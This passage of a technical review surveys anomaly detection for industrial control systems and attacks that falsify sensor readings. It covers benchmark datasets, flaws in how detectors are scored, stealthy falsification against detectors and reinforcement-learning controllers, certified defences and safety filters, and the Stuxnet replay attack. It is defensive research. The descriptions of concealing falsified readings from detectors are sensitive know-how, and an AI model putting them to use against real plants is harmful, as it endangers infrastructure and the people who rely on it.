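The best-known recording comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a room-sized purification plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It turns raw water into about five gallons (19 litres) of drinking water a minute in six stages, each with its own PLC. In late 2015 and early 2016, researchers logged 51 sensor and actuator values every second for 11 days. The plant ran normally for seven days. During the other four, the researchers staged 36 attacks by altering readings and commands on the plant's network before these reached the PLCs, pumps and valves. For example, they falsified a tank level or kept a valve from opening. Twenty-six of the attacks targeted a single point in a single stage. Attacks were under way for about 12% of the four-day log.

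*System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes two similar datasets, WADI and HAI. The table also lists two others that appear in the studies below.

| Dataset | Plant | Variables | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Water treatment test plant | 51 | 7 days normal, 4 days with 36 attacks |
| WADI | Water distribution test plant, which can take water from SWaT | 123 | 14 days normal, 2 days with attacks |
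| HAI | Boiler, turbine and water treatment equipment linked to simulated power generation | 86 | 4 recordings for training, 2 for testing with 50 attacks |
| BATADAL | Simulated water distribution network | 43 | 1 year normal, 14 attacks |
| Gas pipeline | Small system with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve | – | 274,628 network messages, 22% of them from attacks of 35 types |

### What early detectors reported

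In an early test on SWaT, the recurrent network by Goh and colleagues detected nine of ten attacks with four false alarms, but they tested it only on the first of the plant's six stages. Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, used data from the whole plant and all 36 attacks. They trained two detectors on the seven days of normal operation. One was a deep network that estimates how probable each new log entry is, given the earlier ones. The other was a one-class support vector machine (SVM), an older and simpler method that draws a boundary around normal data.

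| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.80 | About two weeks |
| One-class SVM | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.80 | About 30 minutes |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. For comparison, a detector that raised an alarm at every moment of the four days would have an F1 of 0.22.

The network's recall of 0.68 overstates its performance. Inoue and colleagues also list the recall for each attack, and the network raised no alarm during 23 of the 36, while the SVM raised none during 16. Overall recall counts log entries, so a long attack weighs more than a short one, and the 13 attacks that the network detected must have been much longer on average than the others.

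The network usually detected a sensor stuck at an abnormal value, but it missed all three attacks in which a level reading changed gradually, and most of those that only moved a pump or valve. The SVM flagged part of one gradual change. The temporal test on simulated grids also missed most of the slowest changes.

Even these scores depend on information that an operator would not have. Inoue and colleagues chose the network's alarm threshold to give the best F1 on the attack log. When they instead used a normal day to decide when to stop training, the network did much worse on the attacks. For the SVM, they rescaled the attack log by its own mean and variance, which a live monitor would not have until the four days were over. With the mean and variance of the training log, its F1 was only 20–30%. The difference suggests that normal readings shifted between the two parts of the 11-day recording,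 so a threshold could go out of date within days.

### Attacks that were missing from the training data

Many industrial detectors learn from examples of attacks as well as from normal data. They can reach detection rates above 99%, but researchers usually test them on the same types of attack they were trained on. *A False Sense of Security?* (Kus, Wolsing and colleagues, 2022) tested three published detectors (a random forest, an SVM and a recurrent network) on types of attack they had not been trained on. It used the gas-pipeline data, whose 35 attack types fall into seven categories. The researchers removed one category from the training data, retrained each detector, and measured how much of that category it still detected.

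The random forest's recall for false parameter commands fell from 97.8% to 2.2%, and the recurrent network's recall for false commands to the pump and valve fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Precision hardly changed, so it did not reveal the drop. Messages with malicious function codes were the only category in which both detectors kept almost 100% recall.

Two of the categories consist of false sensor readings. Recall for these fell less, by 16 to 52 percentage points, partly because the two resemble each other, so removing one left similar examples in the training data. Kus and colleagues then removed individual attack types from the training data. Three of these types report random pressure values. Without training on them, the detectors still caught the two whose values were absurd, such as 0 or a number with 32 digits, but mostly missed the third, whose values lay within the normal range.

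Kus and colleagues conclude that these detectors work much more like a list of known attacks than a model of normal behaviour. The detector that fitted the known attacks best was often the worst on new ones. They found a similar trade-off between categories. The SVM did worst on four of the seven categories when it had not seen them, but best on the other three. Detectors that learn only from normal data avoid this problem, but Kus and colleagues report that they generally detect fewer attacks and raise more false alarms.

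### Simple baselines, leaking splits and generous scoring

Inoue and colleagues' SVM came within 0.01 of the deep network's F1. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly small gap in a larger comparison of 11 detectors on SWaT, all trained on readings labelled normal. The best detector, a recurrent autoencoder, had an F1 of 0.881. The local outlier factor, which predates deep learning and checks how crowded a reading's neighbourhood is, scored 0.876. Principal component analysis, the basis of the operating-range test on simulated grids, scored 0.813 after 1.5 seconds of training, compared with 140 seconds for the recurrent autoencoder.

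Ozbek and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. For every detector except the recurrent one, they divided the readings at random into training, validation and test sets, so most test readings have a near-copy in the training set, as in the shuffled grid data. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of such data, reports that random division can raise scores substantially, and that the effect grows as detectors examine longer windows.

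Methods that compare a reading with its nearest neighbours benefit most. Three of these detectors used a sample of 50,000 normal readings, or about one for every eight seconds of normal operation. A normal test reading would therefore usually have a stored reading within a few seconds of it, and would look normal for that reason alone.

There may also have been further leakage between the training and test data. Ozbek and colleagues describe their pool as a mixture of the normal and attack recordings, but its size (449,919 readings) and share of attack readings (12.14%) match the four-day attack recording alone. If the pool came only from that recording, the detectors learned normal behaviour from the pauses between the same attacks they were tested on, and the comparison did not test how well they cope with the shift that affected Inoue and colleagues' SVM.

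Training on earlier data and testing on later data is better, as Hoque and colleagues also found in their grid study, but it does not remove every leak. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* lists several that remain. A window can straddle the boundary between the two periods, and researchers may rescale all the data together or set thresholds on the test data. Inoue and colleagues kept the two periods separate but still set thresholds on the test data.

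A detector's score also depends on how researchers count detections. One common rule, point adjustment, counts every moment of an attack as detected if the detector flags at least one. Suppose all attacks last ten minutes, readings arrive every second, and a detector ignores the readings and raises an alarm at random 1% of the time. It has a 99.8% chance of flagging each attack at least once. On data with SWaT's share of attacks, its F1 is about 0.96 with point adjustment, higher than any of the scores above, and 0.02 without it. *PhaseNet++* (2026), which proposes another detector for SWaT, rejects the rule for this reason and scores each window using the detector's unadjusted output.

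Giving a detector credit for a whole attack while still counting false alarms second by second is an error. Counting whole attacks is fine in itself, since an operator may need only one alarm per attack.

Even a fairly computed F1 depends on how common attacks are in the data. A detector with a recall of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 1% has a precision of about 0.91 on SWaT. In a plant that is under attack for one hour a year, the same detector's precision would be below 0.01, so more than 99 of every 100 alarm seconds would be false. An operator learns more from recall and false-alarm rate reported separately than from F1.

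Conti and colleagues found no agreed method for testing industrial detectors and no agreed baseline to compare them with. Published results are also hard to reproduce. Kus and colleagues contacted the researchers behind four other detectors and got one reply, which was a refusal. They rebuilt the detectors themselves but could not reproduce the reported results.

### Falsification with the detector in mind

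The attackers in the SWaT recording were trying to disturb the plant, not to deceive a learned detector. Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, studied attackers who also alter the readings to hide the disturbance. Their attacker can listen to the plant's normal traffic for some time and change readings on their way from the PLCs to the detector, all of them in some tests and only a few in others. The attacker does not know the plant's equations or the detector's threshold.

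They tested four published detectors that learn from data instead of using the plant's equations. They had to rebuild two of them from the published descriptions.

| How the detector works | Data | Recall before | Lowest recall after falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares one sensor's recent history with its normal pattern | One SWaT tank level | 0.63 | 0.061 |
| Checks rules extracted from all the variables | BATADAL | 0.47 | 0.0005 |
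| Forecasts one sensor and adds up the errors | One BATADAL pressure | 0.28 | 0 |
| SVM that compares three sensors at two moments | Simulated SWaT | 1.00 | 0 if all readings are replayed, otherwise 0.77 |

In the first row, the detector's false-alarm rate was 0.07 in the same test, so it raised alarms slightly less often during the attacks than in normal operation. In the second row, controlling 4 of the 43 variables was enough to reduce recall to 0.014.

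In many of the successful cases, the detectors accepted a sequence of false readings that a working plant could not produce, and Erba and Tippenhauer say a human operator would easily notice. They conclude that the first detector had learned how its sensor's values are usually distributed, but not how the process changes over time. Many of the rule-based detector's rules apply only when something changes, so it has little to check when the reported data show no change.

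A detector with an adequate model could have caught these false readings, because they differed from anything the plant could do, so the detection limits in the earlier sections do not explain the failures. Replaying old readings on every sensor defeated the SVM as well, but those readings are genuine apart from the jumps at the start and end. Control engineers developed watermarking for that case.

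The SVM resisted everything else. To find out why, Erba and Tippenhauer retrained one version without its comparison between sensors and another without its comparison over time. Both still scored about 0.99 on the original attacks, yet falsified readings could reduce their recall to zero. A version that learned only from normal data but kept both comparisons remained resistant. The resistance therefore came from checking sensors against each other and over time. The score on the recorded attacks did not predict it, because a detector can score almost perfectly on such a dataset without having learned the physics.

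These results have limits. Two of the detectors monitored a single sensor, and the resistant one monitored only three simulated ones. Erba and Tippenhauer could not reproduce the rule-based detector's published results on SWaT and WADI, so they tested it on BATADAL. They took the first detector's threshold from a published graph.

In an earlier study, *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) tested neural networks that monitor many sensors at once and try to reproduce their input, like the autoencoder for water plants described above. On WADI, altering 4 of 82 sensors reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12. They considered one attacker who knows the detector completely and another who has watched normal operation but knows only that the detector uses deep learning. The less informed attacker's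 falsified data also worked against detectors with other network designs, and the team demonstrated the attacks in real time on a test plant.

They found that simple replay led to more alarms unless it covered at least 95% of the readings. The networks had learned how sensors vary together, and a mixture of old and current readings breaks that pattern. A few authenticated sensors can therefore expose a replay, though not necessarily a better-informed falsification.

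### Looking for the blind spots first

Erba and Tippenhauer recommend adding informed falsifications to the public datasets, so that designers have to test against them, and building detectors that jointly check how readings relate across sensors and over time. They also note that when Kravchik and Shabtai showed that their autoencoder detector withstands falsification, they tested it against a weakened version of the attacker in Erba and colleagues' study.

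A more recent approach helps operators find the gaps in a detector. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026) used data from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. A model predicts the condition of parts such as the cooler and the pump from the readings, and a separate detector checks whether the readings are consistent with each other. For each group of sensors, the researchers calculate how visible a harmful change in the prediction would be to the detector.

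One detector flagged 82.8% of random errors on single channels, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. But in 64.7% of the combinations of a prediction with a group of one to four channels, some small coordinated change would affect the prediction and leave the detector's output the same, to a first approximation. This happened because the detector kept only eight of the 85 numbers it could have checked. A version that kept all 85 had no such blind spots. Two detectors based on neural networks had none either, but harmful changes were far more visible to them in some groups of sensors than in others.

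Falsified readings from the same two sensors could be almost harmless for one prediction and dangerous for another, so an operator has to consider both which decisions depend on a reading and how well the detector covers it.

Auditors rarely have time to check every group. Ten checks that followed the visibility ranking found a median of four confirmed failures, in which the prediction was wrongly reassuring and no alarm sounded. Checking in random order found none, and ranking groups by how close their readings already were to an alarm found two. A simpler ranking, by how strongly the prediction reacts to each group, also found four, so the new measure mainly helps by showing where the detector is weak. The audit assumes that the operator has access to both models, which should normally be true.

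### When attacks get into the training data

All these detectors learned from data the researchers knew was correctly labelled. But no program can prove from a recording alone that it is clean, as the section on learned plant models explained. To measure the effect of contamination, Ozbek and colleagues mixed attack readings labelled as normal into the training data of their 11 detectors, in amounts equal to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean data. Such mislabelling could happen by accident, for example when an engineer exports an archive without its incident labels. In other runs they added random noise to some of the normal readings. The validation data, which set the alarm threshold, and the test data stayed clean.

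| Detector | F1 with clean training data | F1 in the worst contaminated case |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angle-based outlier detection | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histogram method | 0.77 | 0.76 |
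| Cluster-based outlier factor | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Robust covariance | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The five detectors that scored best on clean data lost the most accuracy when the reference data contained attack readings. Three of them fell to scores of 0.20 to 0.22, about the same as an alarm that is always on. With only 1% attack readings, the local outlier factor fell from 0.88 to 0.40 and the recurrent autoencoder from 0.88 to 0.44. Methods that compare a reading with its closest neighbours are fragile because a single attack reading in the reference data makes similar attack readings look normal. Principal component analysis, histograms and isolation forests summarise the whole dataset, so a small share of bad readings changes little.

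The random division of the data probably exaggerates these losses. The mislabelled readings came from the same attacks as the test readings, often from a few seconds away, so the detector was in effect trained to treat those attacks as normal. Contamination by one attack might do less harm to the detection of a different one, but Ozbek and colleagues did not test this. On the other hand, the clean validation data made the test easier, since an operator who overlooks an attack in the training data may well overlook it in the validation data too. Added noise had little effect, but they tried only one size of noise.

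An operator who cannot confirm that archived data is reliable could reasonably accept an F1 score 0.07 lower and use principal component analysis. However, this result comes from one dataset and one set of configurations, and Ozbek and colleagues did not tune all the methods equally.

### A laboratory test of the theory

The experiments so far tested detectors. Umsonst and Sandberg (2021) tested the theory in *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* by comparing the damage it predicts for a hidden attack with the damage they measured. Their plant was a small circuit board with two heaters and two temperature sensors, which a controller held at 40 °C. The controllers and detectors came from equations rather than training.

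The attacker in the experiment knows the models of the plant, the controller and the detector, and can read and alter both temperature readings, but does not know the controller's internal state, the numbers it carries over from one step to the next. Without that state, the attacker cannot tell which readings the controller predicts, so cannot keep the residual small. Umsonst and Sandberg had proved earlier that, for a linear plant with known noise, the attacker can work out this state from the readings unless the controller itself is unstable.

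They compared a controller with and without integral action. Integral action, common in industry, adds up past deviations from the target and keeps correcting until the sum stops growing, which removes small lasting errors. They also compared a chi-squared test with a detector that averages recent residuals.

| Controller | Detector | Predicted largest temperature change | Measured change | Alarms |
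|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without integral action | With memory | 4.8 °C | 3.6 °C | None |
| Without integral action | Chi-squared | 16.8 °C | 18.1 °C | None |
| With integral action | With memory | 9.1 °C | 14.1 °C | Repeated |
| Without integral action, with secret noise | Chi-squared | 18.3 °C | 17.8 °C | Almost at once |

For the controller without integral action, the prediction was close enough to be useful in planning. In the third row, about 2.5 °C of the measured change arose before the main attack began, which leaves a gap of about 2.5 °C between prediction and measurement. The real change exceeded the predicted worst case twice, so the prediction is not a reliable upper limit for design. It uses a linear model around 40 °C, and the real heaters are not linear.

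Both detectors had the same nominal false-alarm rate, but the one with memory allowed about a fifth as much damage as the other. That rate averaged one false alarm every 20 seconds. Control room operators would want far fewer, so they would have to raise the threshold. At one false alarm in 100,000 steps, the hidden damage under the chi-squared test would roughly double in the linear model.

The attack set off the alarm when the controller used integral action. Without integral action, the influence of the controller's past fades, so the attacker's error about the internal state shrank to almost nothing within five minutes. A controller with integral action keeps a running sum that does not fade. In theory the attacker can still work out this sum, but only with exact knowledge of the noise, and the attacker in the experiment had only the operator's assumed values. The attacker's estimate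 was still wrong after 30 minutes, and the small error this left in the predicted readings was enough to set off the alarm.

However, if an attacker learns the controller's internal state in some other way, integral action increases the possible damage (predicted at 9.1 °C versus 4.8 °C). A defender who relies on integral action should therefore also protect the controller's internal data.

Even the successful attacks would have looked odd to an attentive operator. During the main attack, the detector's output stayed almost constant just below the threshold, though noise normally makes it fluctuate. An automatic check for too little variation could have raised an alarm, much as the two-sided test did for machine-generated grid readings.

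For the experiment in the last row of the table, Umsonst and Sandberg added a small secret random signal to the controller's internal state so that the attacker could never estimate that state exactly. The detector's output crossed the threshold almost as soon as the main attack began. The signal made the heater power slightly noisier but hardly affected the temperatures in normal operation.

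## Experiments on learned controllers given false observations

A false reading that gets past a detector does harm through the controller, because a trained policy that receives it issues a command suited to a different state of the plant. The plant responds, the attacker alters the next reading too, and the error can build up from step to step.

Conventional feedback controllers depend on live readings just as much as trained policies do. If a tank's gauge reads 20 cm low, a properly working controller of either kind adds about 20 cm too much water. *Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control*, from a US national laboratory, attributes the vulnerability of trained policies to their dependence on live observations. However, many trained policies differ from conventional controllers in that a slight change in an input can make their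 command jump.

### Small errors and growing errors

Most machine-learning work on false observations limits the size of the error at each step. In the usual setting, as Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Illusory Attacks*, the policy receives

o(k) = s(k) + φ(k), with ‖φ(k)‖ ≤ B

Here s is the true observation, φ is the false part and B is the budget. The convention comes from research on image classifiers, where a limit on the change to the pixels is a proxy for the change being invisible to people. It also makes proofs possible, because researchers can calculate bounds on a network's output for any input within the budget.

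Control theorists usually restrict how detectable the false data can be rather than how large. In an unstable plant, false data can grow without limit and still go undetected.

Suppose a learned controller holds a tank at 200 cm, and someone has proved that the tank stays within its limits as long as the gauge is wrong by at most 5 cm. The gauge then starts to drift, reading another 0.1 cm too low at every 5-second step, which is a tenth of its ordinary noise of 1 cm. The controller keeps the reported level at 200 cm, so the real level rises by 0.1 cm per step. After 50 steps (about four minutes), the error reaches 5 cm, after which the proof no longer applies. After 1,000 steps (83 minutes), the water reaches 300 cm and the tank overflows, while the display still shows 200 cm.

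The proof was correct, but it covered a different case, in which errors can follow any pattern up to 5 cm, including abrupt changes that a smooth drift never produces. Conversely, a controller that handles a slow drift may still respond badly to a small, well-chosen jump, so testing it with one kind of error gives little evidence of how it will handle the other.

### Illusory Attacks

Franzmeyer and colleagues brought statistical detectability into reinforcement learning in a paper later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They require the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observations in a normal run and those in an attacked run to be at most ε. They compute this divergence by averaging over normal runs, not attacked ones, so their ε is not interchangeable with the two defined earlier.

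Franzmeyer and colleagues used four standard simulated tasks: holding a pendulum upright, balancing a pole on a cart, and controlling two walking robots. They trained the policies without attacks and then froze them. The detector, by Haider and colleagues, learns the normal dynamics from unattacked runs. Franzmeyer and colleagues added a cumulative-sum rule that raises a false alarm in about 3% of normal runs. The table compares a conventional attack, which ignores detection, with one that also limits the estimated divergence. Both attacks have a budget of 0.2, on a scale where the largest normal observation is 1.

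| Task | Reward without attack | Reward under conventional attack | Runs detected | Reward under divergence-limited attack | Runs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| Two-legged robot | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| One-legged robot | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 1.6% |

Limiting the attack's divergence to avoid detection made it somewhat less effective in three tasks and almost no less effective on the cart, and the policies failed badly in all four. The detector flagged the limited attack about as often as normal operation, or less often.

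Calculating the divergence exactly was impractical in these tasks, so Franzmeyer and colleagues estimated it and adjusted the limit to the sensitivity of their detector. In the terms used here, the attacks were stealthy against one detector, which does not prove that every detector would fail. The 0% detection rate for the two-legged robot may also help defenders, because the same detector flagged 3.1% of normal runs. The false observations apparently looked more regular than real ones, like the machine-made grid readings that a two-sided test exposed. Franzmeyer and colleagues did not try a lower threshold.

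In another version, the false observations had exactly the same distribution as normal ones, and the detection rate equalled the false-alarm rate. This version relied on symmetries in the starting positions of the four tasks. A plant that runs near one known set point may not have such symmetries. The reward on the cart fell from 500 to 30, but the reward on the one-legged robot fell only from 958 to 679.

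Ten graduate students also watched short clips of the pendulum and the cart and marked those that seemed to show a different system from the introductory video. They marked 34% of the normal clips, 32% of those with the divergence-limited attack, and more than 80% of those with conventional attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the rates for normal and divergence-limited clips. With ten participants who misjudged a third of the normal clips, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. An experienced operator with hours of trend data is also better placed to notice an attack than a student watching a clip of 10 or 100 frames.

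### Learned controllers for power grids

Most experiments on infrastructure controllers limit how much the attacker can change the observations at each step, but don't include a detector for false data. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) simulates a 123-bus distribution grid with 20 solar installations. Every hour, a trained policy sets inverters, capacitors, transformer taps and batteries to keep all voltages within 5% of normal. The attacker knows the policy completely and can change each voltage reading by up to 10% of the normal voltage.

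Over 50 simulated days, the policy allowed 650 voltage violations without an attack, 3,000 under a simple attack and 5,437 under a stronger one. The stronger attack made smaller changes, using the full 10% on 44% of the readings, compared with 92% for the simple attack.

Chung and Zhang then trained new policies on falsified readings, a defence called adversarial training. A policy trained against the simple attack had no violations under that attack and 257 under the stronger one. A policy trained against the stronger attack had no violations under either. It also earned a slightly better reward than the original policy when there was no attack, which suggests that the original was poorly trained and that some of the improvement is unrelated to security.

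The tests used the same 10% limit as the training, so they do not cover larger changes. A 10% change is twice the permitted deviation, and a check against neighbouring meters might expose it, but the simulation included neither a detector nor a fallback controller.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a policy that relieves overloaded lines on the 14-bus test grid by changing how equipment connects at the substations. They ran 35 simulations of up to 28 days each, with three sources of false data, and compared the results with the policy's normal performance.

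| Source of false data | Decisions changed per 1,000 steps | Reward and time until grid failure, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors and missing values | 6 to 34 | Above 90%, except at the highest error rate |
| Attack that changes every value by up to 10% at each step | 1.7 | Above 90% |
| Trained adversary that chooses when and what to alter | 53 | Below 30% |

The trained adversary needed to change only about one decision in 19. Random errors at the highest rate changed one in 30 and did far less damage, so it evidently mattered which decisions changed. The grid also took longer to recover from the trained adversary's disturbances, needing about 1,060 five-minute steps to get as close as it would to its undisturbed course, compared with 290 to 450 for the other sources.

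Tjhay and colleagues took the 10% limit from earlier work that found state estimation misses changes up to that size. But their trained adversary could also replace a value with zero or a very large number, which a residual test would normally catch on a grid with redundant meters. They did not run this test. They also left out the human dispatcher, who could reject the policy's advice in the intended use.

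Robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to deliberate falsification. Hoppe, Bouchkati and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Congestion Management in Low-Voltage Grids*, tested a policy on the layout of a real German low-voltage grid with measurements at only 10% of the buses. The policy reduced the total size of the limit violations by 98.9%, and random meter noise hardly changed this result. Errors in the assumed line parameters did more harm. Hoppe and colleagues did not test errors chosen by an attacker.

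### Drifting sensors, water and cooling

*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments with an error that keeps growing. It uses a simple simulated plant with a single reading, which may drift, become very noisy or freeze. The trained policy adjusts the settings of a conventional controller, within fixed limits, rather than commanding the plant directly. The policies that tuned a predictive controller gave the smoothest response, and an adaptive controller without learning strayed further when readings drifted or froze.

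Better settings cannot remove a drift, however, because the real value is wrong by the whole bias whenever the controller brings the reported value to its target. One of the recovery measures is also hard to interpret. It compares the tracking error after the attack with the error before it, but a controller that returns exactly to its earlier error scores 0, which Garcés and colleagues describe as poor.

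In *Optimal real-time control of water distribution systems undergoing cyber-physical attacks*, Murillo, Salaorni and colleagues (2022) used a trained policy to defend a simulated water network. The policy, which Salaorni (2021) developed in a thesis, operates pumps and valves during an attack. It met customers' demand without overflowing the tanks. The researchers described their results as the first on recovery from attacks in water distribution.

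No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given a learned cooling controller deliberately false readings. Learned cooling control has hardly reached the stage where such tests would matter. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a survey by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of the studies had applied their controller in a real building. The survey lists security and robustness among the obstacles.

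### Policies with certificates

Adversarial training improves results in tests but proves nothing about attacks outside them. Randomized smoothing does come with a proof. The controller adds random noise of typical size σ to every observation before the policy uses it, so a small false part makes little difference to what the policy receives. Suppose that, without an attack, the smoothed policy achieves a goal such as keeping a tank within its limits for a whole run with probability p. Kumar and colleagues proved that under an attack it still does so with probability at least

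Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and B is the total size of the false data over the run, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses each error after seeing everything that has happened so far.

B adds up over the whole run, so the length of the attack matters as much as its size. The table gives the guaranteed probability for p = 99.9% and one sensor.

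| Steps | Constant error of 0.1σ | Error that grows by 0.01σ per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 98.2% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 0% |

After 100 steps, the drifting error is only as large as the noise the controller already adds, but the guaranteed minimum performance is by then too low to be useful. The policy may do much better than this minimum. Adding more noise strengthens the guarantee but makes normal control less accurate.

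Franzmeyer and colleagues tested smoothing and adversarial training as defences. They scored each attack by how much it reduced the policy's reward, with 100 for the most damaging attack. With a budget of 0.05, smoothing lowered the conventional attack's score from 85 to 50, and adversarial training lowered it to 75. With a budget of 0.2, smoothing lowered the score from 87 to 72, and adversarial training lowered it to 79. The results for another attack, which applies only to the cart, are puzzling. At the smaller budget, smoothing raised its score from 3 to 64, yet the paper appears to report this as a 61% improvement. At the larger budget, the score was 97 with or without smoothing.

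Other proofs concern the plant's state instead of the reward. Vu and Doan (2026), in *Fixed-Time Resilient Integral Reinforcement Learning for Input-Constrained Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, prove that their learned controller brings the state into a bounded region around the target within a fixed time, despite persistent false data and disturbances. They tested it on a simulated robot arm. No controller can do this for an unstable plant if every sensor can be falsified arbitrarily, so any such guarantee has to assume some limit on the false data.

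### Safety filters and their error bounds

A safety filter leaves the controller unchanged and replaces a command only when that command could lead to danger. Rober, Rose and How (2026) designed the safety filter *GUARDIAN* for systems in which a neural network estimates the state from sensor data, such as camera images. They assume that an attacker changes each input value by at most ε and that the network's own estimation error has a known bound.

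At every step, verification software calculates the highest and lowest estimates the network could produce for any input within ε of the one received. Widening this range by the network's own error gives a box that must contain the true state. Before operation, another program computes the safe region, which is the set of states from which some command can always keep the system safe, even under the worst disturbances. The filter checks the controller's command against every state in the box. If the command could lead out of the safe region from any of them, the filter replaces it with the command whose worst case is best.

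Rober and colleagues prove that a system that starts in the safe region stays there if two conditions hold. Near the edge of the region, the same direction of control must be safe for all neighbouring states, and engineers can check this in advance. The box must also be small enough compared with the safe region, and the system has to check this during operation.

In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, falsified camera images made the aircraft leave the runway without the filter. With the filter, it stayed on the runway, as did all 100,000 sampled paths consistent with the images. In a navigation task, the filter also kept every run safe, while a similar filter designed as if the estimate were correct did not.

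They also compared GUARDIAN with three filters based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a system may approach its safety limit. These filters allow for estimation error only up to a threshold. Above it, one could find no valid command, and the other two kept the system within a region larger than the safe one, so it could cross its real limit. GUARDIAN continued to work when the error bound doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, because it received the new bound and became more conservative.

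If the attacker exceeds the filter's assumed error bound, the true state may lie outside the box and the theorem no longer applies. In the drifting tank, a filter that allows for 5 cm of error stops the pump when the reported level reaches about 295 cm. The reported level stays at 200 cm, so the filter never stops the pump and the tank overflows. Checking the size of the box does not help, because the filter calculates the box from the same wrong bound. A bound of 100 cm would cover the drift for 83 minutes, but the filter would then stop the pump at a reported 200 cm, the normal target.

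The method is also hard to scale, because the advance calculation usually divides each state variable into steps and covers every combination. With 50 steps per variable, four variables give about 6 million combinations and ten give about 10¹⁷. The theorem also covers only one control input at a time. The method could suit a single tank or valve, but it cannot yet handle a grid with hundreds of state variables.

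### Rule-based limits and fallback control

Rule-based limits need no assumed error bound, but limits that act on sensor readings still depend on those readings being genuine. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel cooling system with several rule-based limits. A trained policy proposes valve positions, and fixed rules let a valve move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. The system takes control away from the policy if the measured rate of comfort violations reaches 60%. So far the policy has run only in shadow mode, on 104 units, where the system records its advice but does not carry it out. Ali and colleagues did not test deliberate falsification.

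The rate limit would reduce the effect of a sudden false reading, because a valve takes 50 minutes to go from closed to open. It would not stop a slow drift in the readings, which never requires a fast valve movement. The rule for removing the policy depends on the room sensors, so false readings that show a comfortable room would keep the policy in control.

A forecasting model in the same system keeps learning from new data. Range checks and a limit on each learning step stop a single bad reading from changing it much. Ali and colleagues argue that the next genuine reading pushes the model back, but no genuine reading follows during a sustained falsification.

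If the drifting tank has a separate float switch that cuts the pump at 290 cm, the switch trips after 900 steps, whatever the policy does or the false gauge shows. A cut-off that uses the same gauge as the policy never trips.

Fallback control, which replaces the learned policy with a simpler one, also needs a trigger. Chung and Zhang mention an earlier scheme for voltage control that switches to local settings when it classifies the central data as compromised. Franzmeyer and colleagues imitated such a response by counting every detected run as harmless. This almost eliminated the effect of the conventional attacks but left the divergence-limited ones nearly as damaging as before. Their rule overstates the benefit of the fallback, since in a real plant an alarm may come after the damage.

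Where detection fails, engineers can still choose how strongly the controller relies on each sensor. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) redesigned a conventional controller for four linked tanks and then falsified one level reading in a simulation. The new design reduced the disturbance in two tanks and increased it in the other two, so the better design depends on in which tanks a wrong level would do the most harm.

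## Incidents and practice in operating infrastructure

Attackers have falsified readings in operating plants at least a few times. The public reports describe what happened to the plants in some detail but contain very little about how well any detector worked.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malware planted in the controllers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* reconstructs the attack from the malware's code and from intelligence about the plant. Natanz enriched uranium gas in thousands of fragile, fast-spinning centrifuges, and a protection system kept the gas pressure within limits. An early version of Stuxnet, submitted to a virus-scanning service in 2007, recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure. The control room's screens and any alarm software would have shown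 normal operation. The plant's regular control program received the same false values, so its automatic rules had no genuine data either.

A monitor that stored a minute of readings could have detected the same 21 seconds repeating, including the noise. Nothing in Langner's account suggests that the plant had one. Physical watermarking is also meant to expose replays, but the check would have had to run on a device the attackers did not control, and they had compromised the controller.

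Langner concludes that the attackers knew the plant's physics and equipment thoroughly, which comes close to the full knowledge that theorists assume. That knowledge could go out of date. Langner writes that almost any change in the plant's configuration would have made the attack useless, and Iran did later change the number of centrifuges and stages in each group. Liu and colleagues made the same point about attackers who work from an old model of a grid.

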